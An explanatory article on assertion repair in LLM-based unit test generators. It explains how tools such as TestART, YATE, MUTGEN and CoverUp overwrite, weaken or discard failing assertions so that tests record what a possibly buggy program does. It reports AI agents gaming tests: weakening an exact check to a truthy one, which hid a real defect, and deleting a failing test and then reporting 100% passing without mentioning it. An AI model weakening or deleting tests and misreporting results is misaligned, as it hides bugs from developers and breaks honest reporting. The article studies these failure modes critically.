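# Assertion repair by execution: how generated tests come to record what the program does

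## What is a test oracle, and where does its expected value come from?

Assertion repair is a step in automated software testing in which a tool changes a failing test until it passes. The tool, today often a language model, first writes a test for a program and runs it. The test fails if the program returns something other than the expected value written in the test. The simplest repair method, overwriting, replaces the expected value with the program's output. This corrects the test if the expected value was wrong, but hides a bug if the program was wrong.

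A unit test is a short piece of code that exercises one small part of a program, usually a single function or class, and checks the result. Programmers keep such tests alongside a project and rerun them after each change. Take a stack, a data structure from which items come off in the reverse of the order in which they went on: `push` adds an item, `pop` removes the latest one and `isEmpty` reports whether any remain. Dinella, Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *TOGA*, use a Java test of `pop` that, slightly rewritten, looks like this:

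```java
Stack<Integer> s = new Stack<>();
s.push(2);
s.pop();
assertEquals(true, s.isEmpty());
```

The first three lines form the test prefix, the part of a test that sets up objects and calls the code under test. Here the call being tested is `s.pop()`, and the other two lines set up for it. The last line is the test oracle, which decides whether the result is right. This oracle is an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail unless some condition holds. It requires `isEmpty` to return the expected value, `true`. If `pop` did not remove the item, `isEmpty` would return `false` and the test would fail.

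An oracle can also check for an exception, which is how Java signals that an operation could not go ahead. For example, calling `pop` on an empty stack should raise an exception, and the test fails if it doesn't. Dinella and colleagues sorted the oracles in a sample of developers' tests into a few patterns: expected exceptions, and assertions that a value is true, false, null or equal to something. These patterns fitted 82% of the tests in a large dataset. In an equality assertion, the expected value is usually a constant in a fixed position, so a tool can easily fill it in or replace it.

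### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. The survey traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Researchers have since become good at generating test inputs automatically, but the automation of oracles has lagged and now limits the rest of test automation. A tool can call `pop` in thousands of situations within a minute, but something still has to supply the right answer for each. For some programs nobody has those answers, because people wrote the program "to determine the answer in the first place", a phrase the survey quotes.

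One simple way to test a program without an expected value is to watch for crashes, since a crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. But this doesn't detect a fault when the program returns a wrong answer without crashing.

Barr and colleagues define what it means for an oracle to be sound and complete. In their definitions, *a* is a run of the program, consisting of its inputs and observed outputs. *D*(*a*) means that the oracle accepts the run, and *G*(*a*) means that the run is correct, as judged by an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), so that it accepts only correct runs. It is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), so that it accepts every correct run. An assertion with a wrong expected value breaks both conditions. If the stack test expected `false` instead of `true`, a working `pop` would fail it and a `pop`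 that removes nothing would pass. The first outcome is a false failure, which means that the test fails because its expected value is wrong, although the program is correct.

### Three sources of an expected value

Suppose a tool has to fill in the first argument of `assertEquals(…, isLeapYear(1900))`. The function is the running example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review that sorts oracles by where their authority comes from.

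The tool could consult a specification, which is any statement of what the program should do, such as a formal description, a requirement or a comment above the function. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 1900 is not a leap year, and the expected value is `false`. An oracle that takes its expected value from a specification is a specification oracle. However, Barr and colleagues observe that specifications often do not exist, and that existing ones go out of date quickly. Ordinary documentation is more common, but it is often partial and ambiguous.

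A language model can also guess the right answer without being shown the rule. It has seen leap years many times in its training text and will probably write `false`. For a function specific to one company's software, it has less to draw on and must infer the purpose from names, comments and the code itself. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They collected 13,866 assertions that the developers of 135 Java projects had written too recently for the models to have seen in training, and asked ten models to write each one from scratch. The shortest prompt contained only the test prefix and the source code of the methods that the test calls. Adding more of the surrounding classes brought no relevant benefit.

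Molinelli and colleagues judged the results partly by mutation testing, which measures how well tests detect planted faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail, excluding those whose change never affects the output. *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) sets out the condition that the unchanged program must pass every test first, because otherwise the tool could not distinguish a planted fault from an existing one.

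The models' assertions reached an average mutation score of 43%, against 45% for the developers' own. Molinelli and colleagues removed every generated assertion that failed on the existing code before computing the score. The 43% therefore measures how many planted faults the remaining assertions caught and doesn't show how often a model's first guess was right.

The third source is the program itself. The tool calls `isLeapYear(1900)` and writes the result into the assertion. This creates a regression oracle, which uses a value from a run of the program to detect later changes. (A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work.) Recording the value takes almost no effort. If the program behaves the same way on every run, the recorded value always matches the version that produced it, so the assertion can't fail falsely on that version or expose a fault in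 it.

If the function is correct, all three sources can lead to the same assertion, `assertEquals(false, isLeapYear(1900))`. A programmer cannot tell from that line alone whether someone worked the value out from the rule or a tool copied it from the output. The difference appears only when the program is wrong. If its author forgot the rule about centuries, the function returns `true` for every year divisible by 4, including 1900. The expected value derived from the specification is still `false`, so the test fails and exposes the bug, whereas the value copied from a run of the program is `true`, so the test passes.

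### Recorded outputs before language models

Programmers treated a program's present behaviour as the standard long before language models existed. In regression testing, they rerun old tests on a new version of a program. Barr and colleagues point out that this assumes the previous version can serve as an oracle for whatever was not meant to change.

Xie (2006), in *Augmenting Automatically Generated Unit-Test Suites with Regression Oracle Checking*, automated the recording of expected values. Test generators of the time produced sequences of calls with few checks, and some relied on uncaught exceptions alone. Xie's tool, Orstra, ran these tests, captured the methods' return values and the resulting object states, and inserted assertions that check for the same values in later runs. In Xie's example, a generated test pushes the number 3 onto a stack of limited size. Orstra adds assertions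 that the stack is then not empty, is not full, holds one element and contains 3. These assertions were meant to catch new faults in later versions. One complication Xie listed is that some changes in behaviour, such as bug fixes, are not faults.

*Feedback-directed random test generation* (Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues, 2007) presented the method behind Randoop, a tool that assembles random sequences of calls to Java classes. According to its manual (Randoop, 2024), the tool writes two kinds of test into separate files. Error-revealing tests fail from the start because the code breaks a general rule, such as that every object must be equal to itself. Regression tests pass from the start because they assert the values the code currently returns or the exceptions it currently throws. By default, Randoop treats an exception as correct behaviour because it cannot determine which inputs a method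 is meant to accept. A programmer who follows the manual fixes the errors first and then adds the regression tests to the project.

EvoSuite, another generator for Java, searches for tests that reach as many branches of the code as possible, then adds assertions, using mutants to choose which observations are worth asserting. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) describes these assertions as a concise summary of current behaviour. Where that behaviour was faulty, the tester was supposed to notice and correct the assertion. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on this division of labour, in which 97 people wrote tests for Java classes containing planted faults, either by hand or with EvoSuite's help. The tool raised code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, by as much as 300%, but made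 no measurable difference to the number of bugs that people found. The classes were small and most participants in the first experiment came from a university department, so the result may not carry over to professionals working on code they know. It does suggest that checking recorded values takes effort, and that giving people more assertions to look at is not enough to help them find more faults.

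Programmers also record outputs by hand, usually when they inherit old code that nobody fully understands. In *Characterization Testing*, Michael Feathers demonstrates this on a function that seems to strip web-page tags out of text. The programmer writes an assertion with a dummy expected value, `null`, and runs it. The failure message shows that the function returned "plain text", so the programmer pastes this into the assertion and names the test after the behaviour. Feathers concedes that this feels like cheating, but the aim is to find out what the code does and to notice if a later rewrite changes it. Given an empty pair of angle brackets, the function returns an empty string, and whether that is a bug depends on what the surrounding system needs. As a beginner, Feathers once fixed a bug, and users complained that they had relied on it.

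Snapshot tests made the same procedure a standard feature of testing tools. In Jest, a testing framework for JavaScript, the first run of a snapshot test stores the output, often the text of a piece of a web page, in a file, and later runs compare new output with the stored copy. After an intended change, the programmer runs Jest with `--updateSnapshot`, which replaces every failing snapshot with the new output. Jest's *Snapshot Testing* guide tells programmers to fix any bugs first, so that they aren't recorded, and to review snapshots as they would review code. It also cautions against habitually regenerating snapshots when tests fail without looking for the cause. Since version 20, Jest by default no longer writes new snapshots on servers that check code automatically, because a new snapshot always passes.

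### When the recorded value is wrong

The stack shows how a recording goes bad. Dinella and colleagues imagine a faulty `pop` whose body is empty, so that calling it does nothing. A generator that records outputs builds the familiar prefix: create a stack, push 2, call `pop`. It then calls `isEmpty`. The 2 is still there, so the answer is `false`, and the generator writes:

```java
assertEquals(false, s.isEmpty());
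```

This test passes, and because it calls `pop`, a coverage report counts the method as tested. But the assertion now requires a stack to still hold its only item after a caller has removed it. A developer who later fixes `pop` will see the test fail and may reasonably suspect the fix. Checking for crashes would also miss the fault, because an empty method raises no exception, even on an empty stack, where a correct `pop` should. To catch the fault, a test needs an expected value from outside the program, such as the rule that a push followed by a pop leaves a new stack empty. Assertion repair can discard that value even after a model has supplied it. The model writes `true`, the test fails on the faulty `pop`, and assertion repair changes `true` to `false`.

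Expected values can also shape new code, because passing tests can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its high-scoring outputs more likely. The training system samples candidate programs from the model and runs each one against the tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare two ways to score a program, giving it either 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests that pass. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, recommend this kind of reward as the basis for training models to write code from a description, wherever there is a way to check the result.

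## How does a pipeline make a failing assertion pass?

Automatic assertion repair is older than test generation by language models. *ReAssert* (Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues, 2009) presented a tool that suggests repairs for Java tests that began to fail after someone changed the program. Such a test may fail because the change broke the program, or because the change was deliberate and the test is now out of date. The tool could not distinguish these cases, so it only proposed edits, and a programmer decided whether to accept them.

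In an example from Daniel and colleagues, a test puts two red pens at $3 each into a shopping cart, applies a buy-one-get-one-free coupon and expects a total of 3.0. The shop then restricts the coupon to black pens. The updated program correctly charges 6.0, so the test fails. ReAssert reruns the test, records the values that reach the failing assertion and proposes 6.0 as the new expected value. The programmer sees the old and new versions side by side and can accept the edit with one click. ReAssert can also swap `assertTrue` for `assertFalse`, change "less than" to "greater than or equal to", or wrap a call in code that expects an exception.

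Two research groups tried ReAssert on 37 failures in their own software. It proposed a repair for every failure, but the groups accepted only 29, because the other eight failures had exposed new faults in the programs. Applying every repair without the programmer's approval would have hidden those faults. In a separate experiment, 18 people changed a small shopping program and updated its tests, nine with ReAssert and nine without. The group with ReAssert introduced 12 bugs and the other group 8. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but most participants worried that the tool would make developers careless.

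Some users also used ReAssert to write new tests, leaving the expected value blank and letting the tool fill in whatever the program returned.

### The repair loop, step by step

Later tools let a language model write the test and then apply the edits without asking anyone. They follow a cycle that Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, describe as generate, validate and repair. The leap-year function shows what happens in each round. Suppose its author wrote down the full rule in a comment but forgot half of it in the code:

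```java
/** A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that
    a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. */
static boolean isLeapYear(int year) {
    return year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The pipeline gives this function to a model and asks for tests. The model knows the calendar, or reads the comment, and writes a correct assertion about 1900:

```java
assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900));
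```

Next, the pipeline compiles the test. A missing import or a misspelled method name would make compilation fail, and the pipeline would have to fix it before continuing. Such repairs carry little risk because, if the program itself compiles, the mistake must be in the test, and fixing it doesn't require assuming what the function should return.

The test compiles, so the pipeline runs it. The function returns `true` and the assertion fails. Now the pipeline reads the failure message. If the model had written `assertEquals(false, isLeapYear(1900))`, the message would contain both values, `expected:<false> but was:<true>`, and a simple text pattern could extract them. A failed `assertFalse` reports no values, but the tool doesn't need any, since `true` is the only other possibility. It edits the line:

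```java
assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900));
```

This is overwriting, because `assertFalse` sets the expected value to `false` and the edit replaces that value with the observed one. The pipeline reruns the test, which passes, and keeps it. The test will fail once someone adds the century rule.

If the function had been right and the model's assertion wrong, the pipeline would have made the same kind of edit and produced a correct test. It cannot distinguish the two cases because it compares the test only with the program, not with the calendar.

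Pipelines limit the number of repair rounds because a model can keep making and undoing the same change. Kiecker and colleagues allowed up to ten repairs and counted how many tasks each tool had completed after each one. When they simply asked models to write tests and returned the errors, the number of completed tasks rose on average by 267% after the first repair, 92% after the second and 11.5% after the third. Across all the tools they studied, including those for writing and translating programs, most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs. Completing a task generally meant passing automatic checks such as compiling and running, so a repair that made a correct assertion wrong would still count as a success.

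### Who decides what the new assertion says?

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *TestART*, a generator that uses GPT-3.5 and repairs tests with fixed templates, after finding that the model tended to repeat its own mistakes when asked to correct them. One template adds missing imports. The other four, T2 to T5, change tests that compile but fail.

T2 replaces an assertion with its opposite, swapping `assertTrue` and `assertFalse`, or `assertNull` and `assertNotNull`. It would make the edit in the leap-year example. T3 handles `assertEquals` by extracting the expected and actual values from the test report and replacing the expected value in the assertion with the actual one. Gu and colleagues call the replacement "the correct current actual value". They chose not to change `assertEquals` to `assertNotEquals`, which would also make the test pass, because they wanted the assertion to keep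 checking the output.

T4 and T5 deal with exceptions. If a call raises an exception that the test didn't expect, T4 wraps the call like this:

```java
try {
    obj.method1();
} catch (ExceptionType e) {
    // Expected
}
```

T5 adds another `catch` block when the test already allows for a different exception. As printed, neither template makes the test fail if the call returns normally, so the repaired test passes even without the exception that was observed. ReAssert's equivalent puts a `fail()` statement directly after the call, so the repaired test at least requires the exception. T4 also removes the one check that needs no expected value, which is that the call doesn't crash. If `method1` crashes because of a bug, the repaired test treats the crash as expected behaviour.

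If the templates don't work, TestART prompts the model once for a repair and discards tests that still fail when the attempts run out.

YATE (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025), a generator tested mainly with GPT-4o-mini, uses similar rules but is stricter about exceptions. It first replaces explicit expected values, such as numbers and text, with the observed ones and reverses assertions such as `assertTrue` and `assertNotNull`. If an exception stopped the test, YATE replaces the last assertion with one that requires this exception. If the test expected an exception and none came, YATE inverts the check, so that `assertThrows` becomes `assertDoesNotThrow`. It sends whatever still fails to the model with the error log, for up to three rounds by default. YATE undoes any edit that stops the test from compiling.

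The one restriction is a list of exceptions that YATE will not record. By default, these are exceptions caused by the incorrect use of mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of the program. Such exceptions indicate a badly written test. YATE has no corresponding list for signs of a bug in the program. Konstantinou and colleagues place the procedure in regression testing, where a tool can fix a failing assertion "just by observing the actual program outputs". They acknowledge that it is much harder to determine whether a passing assertion ought to fail.

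MUTGEN uses a model even for mechanical edits. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was designed to raise the mutation score and used Llama 3.3 to write and repair the tests. The repair prompt contains the failing test, its error message and six rules, and the model must pick one rule. For a failed `assertEquals`, the prompt describes the failure message as `expected:error_value but was:correct_value`, and the model must replace the expected value with the correct one. For a failed `assertTrue` or `assertFalse`, the model must swap the function name and change nothing else.

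These labels mark the program's output as correct, whatever the test expects. If the model had written the leap-year assertion as `assertEquals(false, isLeapYear(1900))`, the prompt would present `false` as the error and `true` as the correct value. A capable model might notice that 1900 was not a leap year, but none of the six rules lets it report a fault in the program. Wang and colleagues state that they assume the original code is correct and that this assumption can lead to incorrect oracles.

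The model often failed to repair the tests. It fixed 52% of 1,254 failing tests for one set of programming exercises and 47% of 2,742 for a harder set. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the tests that still failed and attributed 74% of the failures to incorrect oracles, such as a wrong expected output. The other tests raised exceptions because their inputs were invalid.

### What the repairs gain

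Gu and colleagues tested TestART on 8,192 methods from five open-source Java projects. GPT-3.5 alone produced passing tests for 49.91% of the methods, and the repairs raised this to 78.55%. Of the 28.6-point gain, 12.7 points came from a drop in compile errors and 16.0 from a drop in runtime errors, which include failed assertions. Failed `assertEquals` statements made up 40% of the runtime errors, and T3 repaired 65.37% of these. T3 worked less well on complicated data types, whose values are hard to copy into a line of code. Failed boolean assertions made up another 25%, and T2 repaired almost all of them. By these figures, overwriting removed about half of the runtime errors.

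GPT-3.5's error rates are long out of date, although Huawei has built TestART into its programming plugins with its own model. Later models also write assertions that fail. In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 500 Java tests, each missing one assertion, and asked it to write the missing one. With a single prompt and no repair, 17.2% of the completed tests ran but failed, and another 21.4% did not compile or crashed. The developers' own assertions passed in every case.

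YATE's results make it easier to see which repair does what, because Konstantinou and colleagues report separately how many tests compiled and how many passed. They compared YATE with a plain setup, in which the model got up to five rounds to fix tests that did not compile but no repair of failed assertions. When the model wrote tests for a whole class at a time, the results across six Java projects were:

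| | Plain prompting | YATE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 3,232 | 4,948 |
| Compiled | 88.64% | 94.60% |
| Passed | 50.53% | 90.18% |
| Passed, as a share of those that compiled | 57.0% | 95.3% |

The plain setup's main weakness was that many of its tests failed after compiling. If its compiled tests had passed as often as YATE's, with no change in the share that compiled, the overall pass rate would have risen from about 51% to 84%. If its tests had instead compiled as often as YATE's, with no change in the share of compiled tests that passed, the rate would have reached only 54%. The gap was widest in a library for connecting to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, where 509 of the 515 plain tests compiled but only 73 passed, whereas 825 of YATE's 840 tests passed. YATE also gives the model more guidance before it writes anything, so better first drafts may account for part of the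 improvement. Even so, most of the rise in the pass rate came after compilation, when YATE applies its rules for assertions.

Konstantinou and colleagues also ran an ablation study, in which they took out one component of YATE at a time and measured how much worse the tests became. For the two kinds of repair, they did not switch the component off but replaced it with the plain method of returning error messages to the model, for up to five rounds. The averages over the six projects were:

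| Version of YATE | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.94% | 43.98% |
| Plain feedback for compile errors | 49.39% | 32.07% |
| Plain feedback for failed assertions | 51.63% | 33.27% |

Compilation repair and assertion repair matter about equally for line coverage, with compilation slightly ahead. The test prefix runs the same lines whatever the assertion expects, but assertion repair still affects coverage because Konstantinou and colleagues removed failing tests before they measured anything. Repairing the assertion saves the whole test, including a prefix that may reach code no other test reaches. The best argument for assertion repair is that a model can choose a useful input and then miscalculate the output, and discarding the test would waste that input.

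Compilation probably affects these results more than it affects the pass rates, because filtering discarded the whole file if it didn't compile but only the individual test if an assertion failed. The ablation compares YATE's combination of fixed rules and model repair with model repair alone, so it also doesn't show what happens without any assertion repair. The combination scores about 13 points higher on line coverage and 11 points higher on mutation score.

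### Repair after the comments are gone

TestART and MUTGEN remove comments from the program before the model writes its tests. In the leap-year function, the century rule appears only in the comment. Without it, the model's input is a function that returns `true` whenever the year is divisible by 4.

The model may still get the leap-year rule from its training, but for a company's own discount rule it will probably take the expected value from the code. The test will then pass the first time and need no repair, but its expected value will still reflect the bug.

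Gu and colleagues remove comments partly to shorten the prompt and partly because a comment that contradicts the code can mislead the model. This is sensible if the code is right and the comment is out of date. But a contradiction can also be a sign of a bug, and it is the only sign of the bug in the leap-year function.

MUTGEN replaces the comments with a summary. It prompts the model to describe the code's purpose and input format in one to three sentences, then gives the summary and the uncommented code to the model that writes the tests. Information from the comments can survive only if the summariser's input includes the comments. Wang and colleagues do not say outright that it does, but it probably does, because their summary template calls for "source code" while their test-generation template specifies "source code without comments". They also describe their comparison method as using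 the comments through summarisation.

Even then, a short summary can lose the detail that matters. Wang and colleagues print a summary of a date-checking function whose original comment lists the conditions for a valid date. The summary mentions "specific rules regarding month and day ranges" but doesn't give them. A similar summary of `isLeapYear` might describe the function as determining whether a year is a leap year according to the calendar rules, which would omit the century exception. Replacing the summaries with the original comments lowered MUTGEN's mutation score more than any other change to its design. But that score is calculated on the assumption that the current code is correct, so it cannot show whether a summary left out a rule that the code breaks.

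### Asking, weakening and discarding

A pipeline can also get rid of a failing assertion without copying the program's output into it. It can ask a model to fix the test in whatever way the model chooses, weaken the assertion until it accepts the output, or discard the test. These methods have different effects once someone corrects the program, as the leap-year test shows:

| What happens to the test | Assertion afterwards | With the faulty function | With the corrected function |
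|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))` | fails | passes |
| Overwriting | `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` | passes | fails |
| Weakening | `assertNotNull(isLeapYear(1900))` | passes | passes |
| Discarding | none | no test | no test |

Asking a model to fix the failure can lead to any of the outcomes in these rows. MockMill, the generator in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026), returns the error log to the model until every test passes or the retries run out. By default it treats a failure as a problem with the test, though users can inspect failing tests if they suspect a bug. Given the leap-year failure, a model could flip the assertion. It could also change 1900 to 1901, which makes `assertFalse` pass but leaves the century rule untested. If it keeps the correct assertion, `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))`, the test will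 fail again in the next round.

Asking a model to repair an assertion can amount to overwriting the expected value. TestUpdater, from *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement* (2025), revises existing tests after a program changes. When an assertion fails, it puts the expected and actual values into the repair prompt. The model can use them differently, but copying the actual value into the assertion is the easiest way to make the test pass. TestUpdater stops after two attempts because the model tends to loop without making progress after that.

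*LLMLOOP* (2026) gives the model more freedom. The system writes both programs and tests, and when one of its own tests fails, the model may change the test, the program or both. It could therefore respond to the leap-year failure by adding the century rule to the program, but flipping the assertion would also make the test pass. When the user supplied the test, LLMLOOP treats the test as correct and asks the model to change only the program.

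Weakening keeps an assertion but makes it accept more outcomes. Li and colleagues give an example from ChatAssert, an earlier tool that returns test failures to a model. The test adds a connection to a pool, and the model first asserts that the pool named "default" contains exactly one connection. This fails, so the model asserts that the number is greater than zero. When this fails too, it asserts only that the object managing the connections exists. The first assertion would have been right with the correct pool name. Overwriting would have kept the wrong name, but the assertion would still have checked for a specific number, whichever one the program returned. Li and colleagues call the drift towards easier assertions the Self-Repair Trap, and found that assertions which passed only after several repairs tended to catch fewer planted faults.

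*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a system of AI agents. In its fourth attempt to repair a test, an agent changed `toBe(5)`, which requires exactly 5, to `toBeTruthy()`, which would also accept 4 or 6. The edit hid a real defect. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) guards against this by having another model compare each repaired test with the developers' version. That model looks for weakened oracles but does not verify the whole repair, so an equally strict but wrong assertion might still go undetected.

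Discarding failing tests removes the false failures along with any test that failed because of a bug. A pipeline may discard tests by design, as TestART does when its repairs run out, but an agent may also do it unprompted. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, an agent that could not fix one test deleted it, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed without mentioning the deleted one.

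*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) keeps such tests by overwriting their expected values with the outputs of a reference solution, a separate program assumed to be correct. Discarding every suite that failed on the reference solution would have left only 4% to 21% of the suites. TestART and YATE make the same edit, but here the value comes from outside the program under test. For the year 1900, a correct reference solution returns `false`, so the model's `assertFalse` would stay and the faulty `isLeapYear` would fail the test.

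## How common is it for test generators to treat the program as right?

Test generators that use language models usually treat the program as right when a test fails. Fewer seem to overwrite the expected value by a fixed rule. TestART and YATE do, and MUTGEN's prompt gives the model a rule with the same effect. Jest's `--updateSnapshot` also overwrites by rule, but only when a programmer runs it. Many other tools either ask the model to fix the failing test or discard it. In each case, the tests that remain agree with the program.

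Mughal and Bilal found that 17 of 83 studies took the expected behaviour mainly from the existing code or its tests. This is the closest thing to a count, though they did not count overwriting itself. Their figure probably understates how many generators treat the program as right, because they excluded tools that aim only at coverage.

### Asking the model to fix the test

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024) observe that test generators generally assume the source code is correct. Their tool, CoverUp, finds the parts of a Python project that the existing tests never run, shows the model a short excerpt and asks for tests that reach those lines. It runs each new test several times. If one fails, the next prompt contains the error message and the instruction "Modify the test to correct it". The model can look up more of the source code, but it must answer with Python code only, which leaves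 no obvious place to report a bug.

In the example that Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger print, the program shortens text and puts a placeholder where it cut something off. The model's test sets a placeholder with a space at each end and expects a length of 11, which doesn't count the spaces, but the program returns 13. After seeing the error, the model wrote a usable test, but the paper does not print it, so readers cannot tell whether the model copied the 13 or changed something else.

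Unlike TestART and MUTGEN, CoverUp keeps the program's comments, because its designers found that they help the model understand the code. With the faulty leap-year function, the model would therefore still see the century rule when the test failed, but CoverUp would prompt it to change the test. CoverUp also rejects every test in a response if any of them fails, so one correct but failing assertion can keep several good tests from being accepted. Nearly 40% of CoverUp's successful tests came from continuing the conversation after a first attempt. That share includes tests that ran without error but didn't raise coverage, so it doesn't show how often the model changed an expected value.

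TestPilot, a generator for JavaScript, provides a clear case of a model overwriting a value without a rule. Schäfer, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Unit Test*, tested it on 25 packages, mainly with GPT-3.5. When a test fails, TestPilot gives the model the test and the error message, followed by a comment that introduces a fixed version. One test joined two lists of three text fragments each and expected six fragments. The program returned five, because it merges neighbouring fragments that have the same formatting. The error message was "expected 5 to equal 6", and the model wrote the same test again with one number changed:

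```javascript
assert.equal(delta3.ops.length, 6);  // first version
assert.equal(delta3.ops.length, 5);  // after the error message
```

The program was right here, so the edit improved the test.

However, such repairs were rare. In the median package, 19.2% of failures came from assertions, and the second attempt fixed only 11.1% of those on average. TestPilot is designed to repair tests, but it makes only one such attempt per failing test and returns only passing tests, so with GPT-3.5 it discarded most of the tests whose assertions failed.

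TestPilot also tries prompts with extra information, such as comments and usage examples from a package's documentation, so an expected value can come from a specification. But if the program's behavior differs from its documentation, a test that expects the documented value fails, and TestPilot still prompts the model to fix the test.

ChatUniTest, a Java generator, accepts a test only after it parses, compiles and runs without error. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatUniTest*, gave it two fixed rules, which close unfinished brackets and copy missing imports but don't change expected values. Any remaining error goes to the model, which had up to five attempts in their evaluation. Chen and colleagues state that both compile errors and run-time errors trigger repair, and they list failed assertions among the errors that developers would otherwise have to fix by hand. Altmayer Pizzorno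 and Berger, however, describe ChatUniTest's model repairs as limited to compile errors, a description that fits ChatTester, the tool in *No More Manual Tests?* (2023).

Chen and colleagues demonstrate ChatUniTest with a failing assertion, which they present as detecting a defect. The method under test should report whether two pieces of text are equal, but it checks whether they are the same object. The generated test passes it two separate `StringBuilder` objects, each containing "test", and asserts that it returns `true`. It returns `false`, so the test fails. Under the procedure they describe, though, this failure would send the test to the model for repair, and changing `assertTrue` to `assertFalse` would make it pass and hide the defect.

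*Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* assumes a regression-testing scenario, so its tool, MockMill, treats failures as problems with the test. But MockMill also gets expected values from outside the program. Developers who replace a component with a mock must specify what the mock returns, and MockMill collects these values and instructs the model to use them in tests of the real component. If the real component returns something else, the mock may be out of date or the component may have a bug.

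The repair prompt gives the model no way to report that the component, rather than the test, is wrong. It contains the component's source code, the tests and the error message, and it forbids explanations and comments. If a repair fails, the model must try a significantly different approach. Keeping a correct assertion that fails because the component is wrong would therefore violate the prompt.

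In *GEM*, Celik and Mahmoud describe their framework as "implementation driven", meaning that its feedback comes from the program and not from requirements or reference outputs. GEM, which works with Python, Java and C++, gives the model up to three attempts to repair failing tests. It then runs mutation testing, shows the model up to ten mutants that the tests missed and prompts it for stronger assertions. It runs the new tests and repairs them again if necessary. With the faulty leap-year function, the repair stage could flip the assertion about 1900, and the mutation stage could add equally wrong assertions about 1800 and 2100. Celik and Mahmoud acknowledge that a higher mutation score in this setup is not independent evidence that the tests match a specification.

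The amount of repair the tests needed varied by model. On a set of simple Java exercises, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 0.45 repair attempts per program and ended with working tests for 99% of the programs. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 1.47 attempts and succeeded on 73%. Some attempts fixed compile errors, so these averages do not measure how often an assertion was wrong.

### Discarding the test

In *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe TestGen-LLM, a tool that extends developers' existing tests for Instagram and Facebook. Each new test must compile, pass five times in a row and raise coverage. Alshahwan and colleagues accept that a failing test may have found a fault, but they consider a wrong assertion more likely. They wanted a fully automatic process, and the tool had no oracle to tell the two cases apart, so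 it discards every failing test without trying to repair it.

In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests compiled and 57% passed reliably. About a quarter of the tests that compiled therefore failed at least once, and the tool's filters discarded them. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tool's suggestions, but they never saw the discarded tests.

Discarding failing assertions never changes a correct expected value to a wrong one, but it still favors assertions that agree with the program. If the model writes two assertions about 1900, one expecting `true` and the other `false`, only the one that matches the faulty leap-year function's output is kept.

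Qodo Cover, formerly CoverAgent, is an open-source tool based on Meta's design. According to Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, it generates several tests, removes those that do not run or pass, keeps those that raise coverage and starts again, for up to five rounds by default. They add that MuTAP, a generator guided by mutants, filters its tests in a similar way.

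Qodo Cover's prompt also has a "Failed Tests" section, which its developer, Qodo, added so that the model would not repeat tests that were broken or did not raise coverage. This saves effort if the tests were wrong. If a test failed because of a bug, however, the prompt steers the model away from the input that exposed it. After a failed assertion about 1900, for example, the model might avoid all century years. Mathews and Nagappan warn that the tool may ignore the parts of a program where bugs are most likely. They still consider CoverUp more likely to record buggy behavior as correct, because it tries to repair failing tests.

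### Leaving the failure to a person

A tool can also leave the decision to a developer. ReAssert proposed edits, and Randoop saves error-revealing tests in a separate file. GitHub Copilot's test-writing command did not run the tests it wrote when Mathews and Nagappan studied it in 2024, so developers received the failing tests along with the passing ones and had to work out for themselves which failures mattered.

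IssueSpecter, from *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026), looks for hidden bugs in code and writes issue reports with a severity rating, steps to reproduce the problem and a suggested fix. This avoids assuming that the code is right, but someone still has to check whether each suspected bug is real.

Recent commercial tools run tests as well as write them, but their makers don't always explain clearly how the tools handle failures. Qodo advertises that its coding assistant can "auto-fix failures", which could mean changing either the test or the program. Microsoft (2026) compared a specialised test-writing agent with the standard Copilot on 152 tasks. The final test suites passed in 149 tasks with the specialised agent and in 147 with the standard one. These figures don't include how many tests failed along the way or what the agents changed to make them pass.

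The designs compare as follows:

| Tool | When a test fails | If repair does not work |
|---|---|---|
| TestART | overwrites by rule, then asks the model | discards the test |
| CoverUp | asks the model to modify the test | does not save the test |
| TestPilot | asks the model once for a fixed version | does not return the test |
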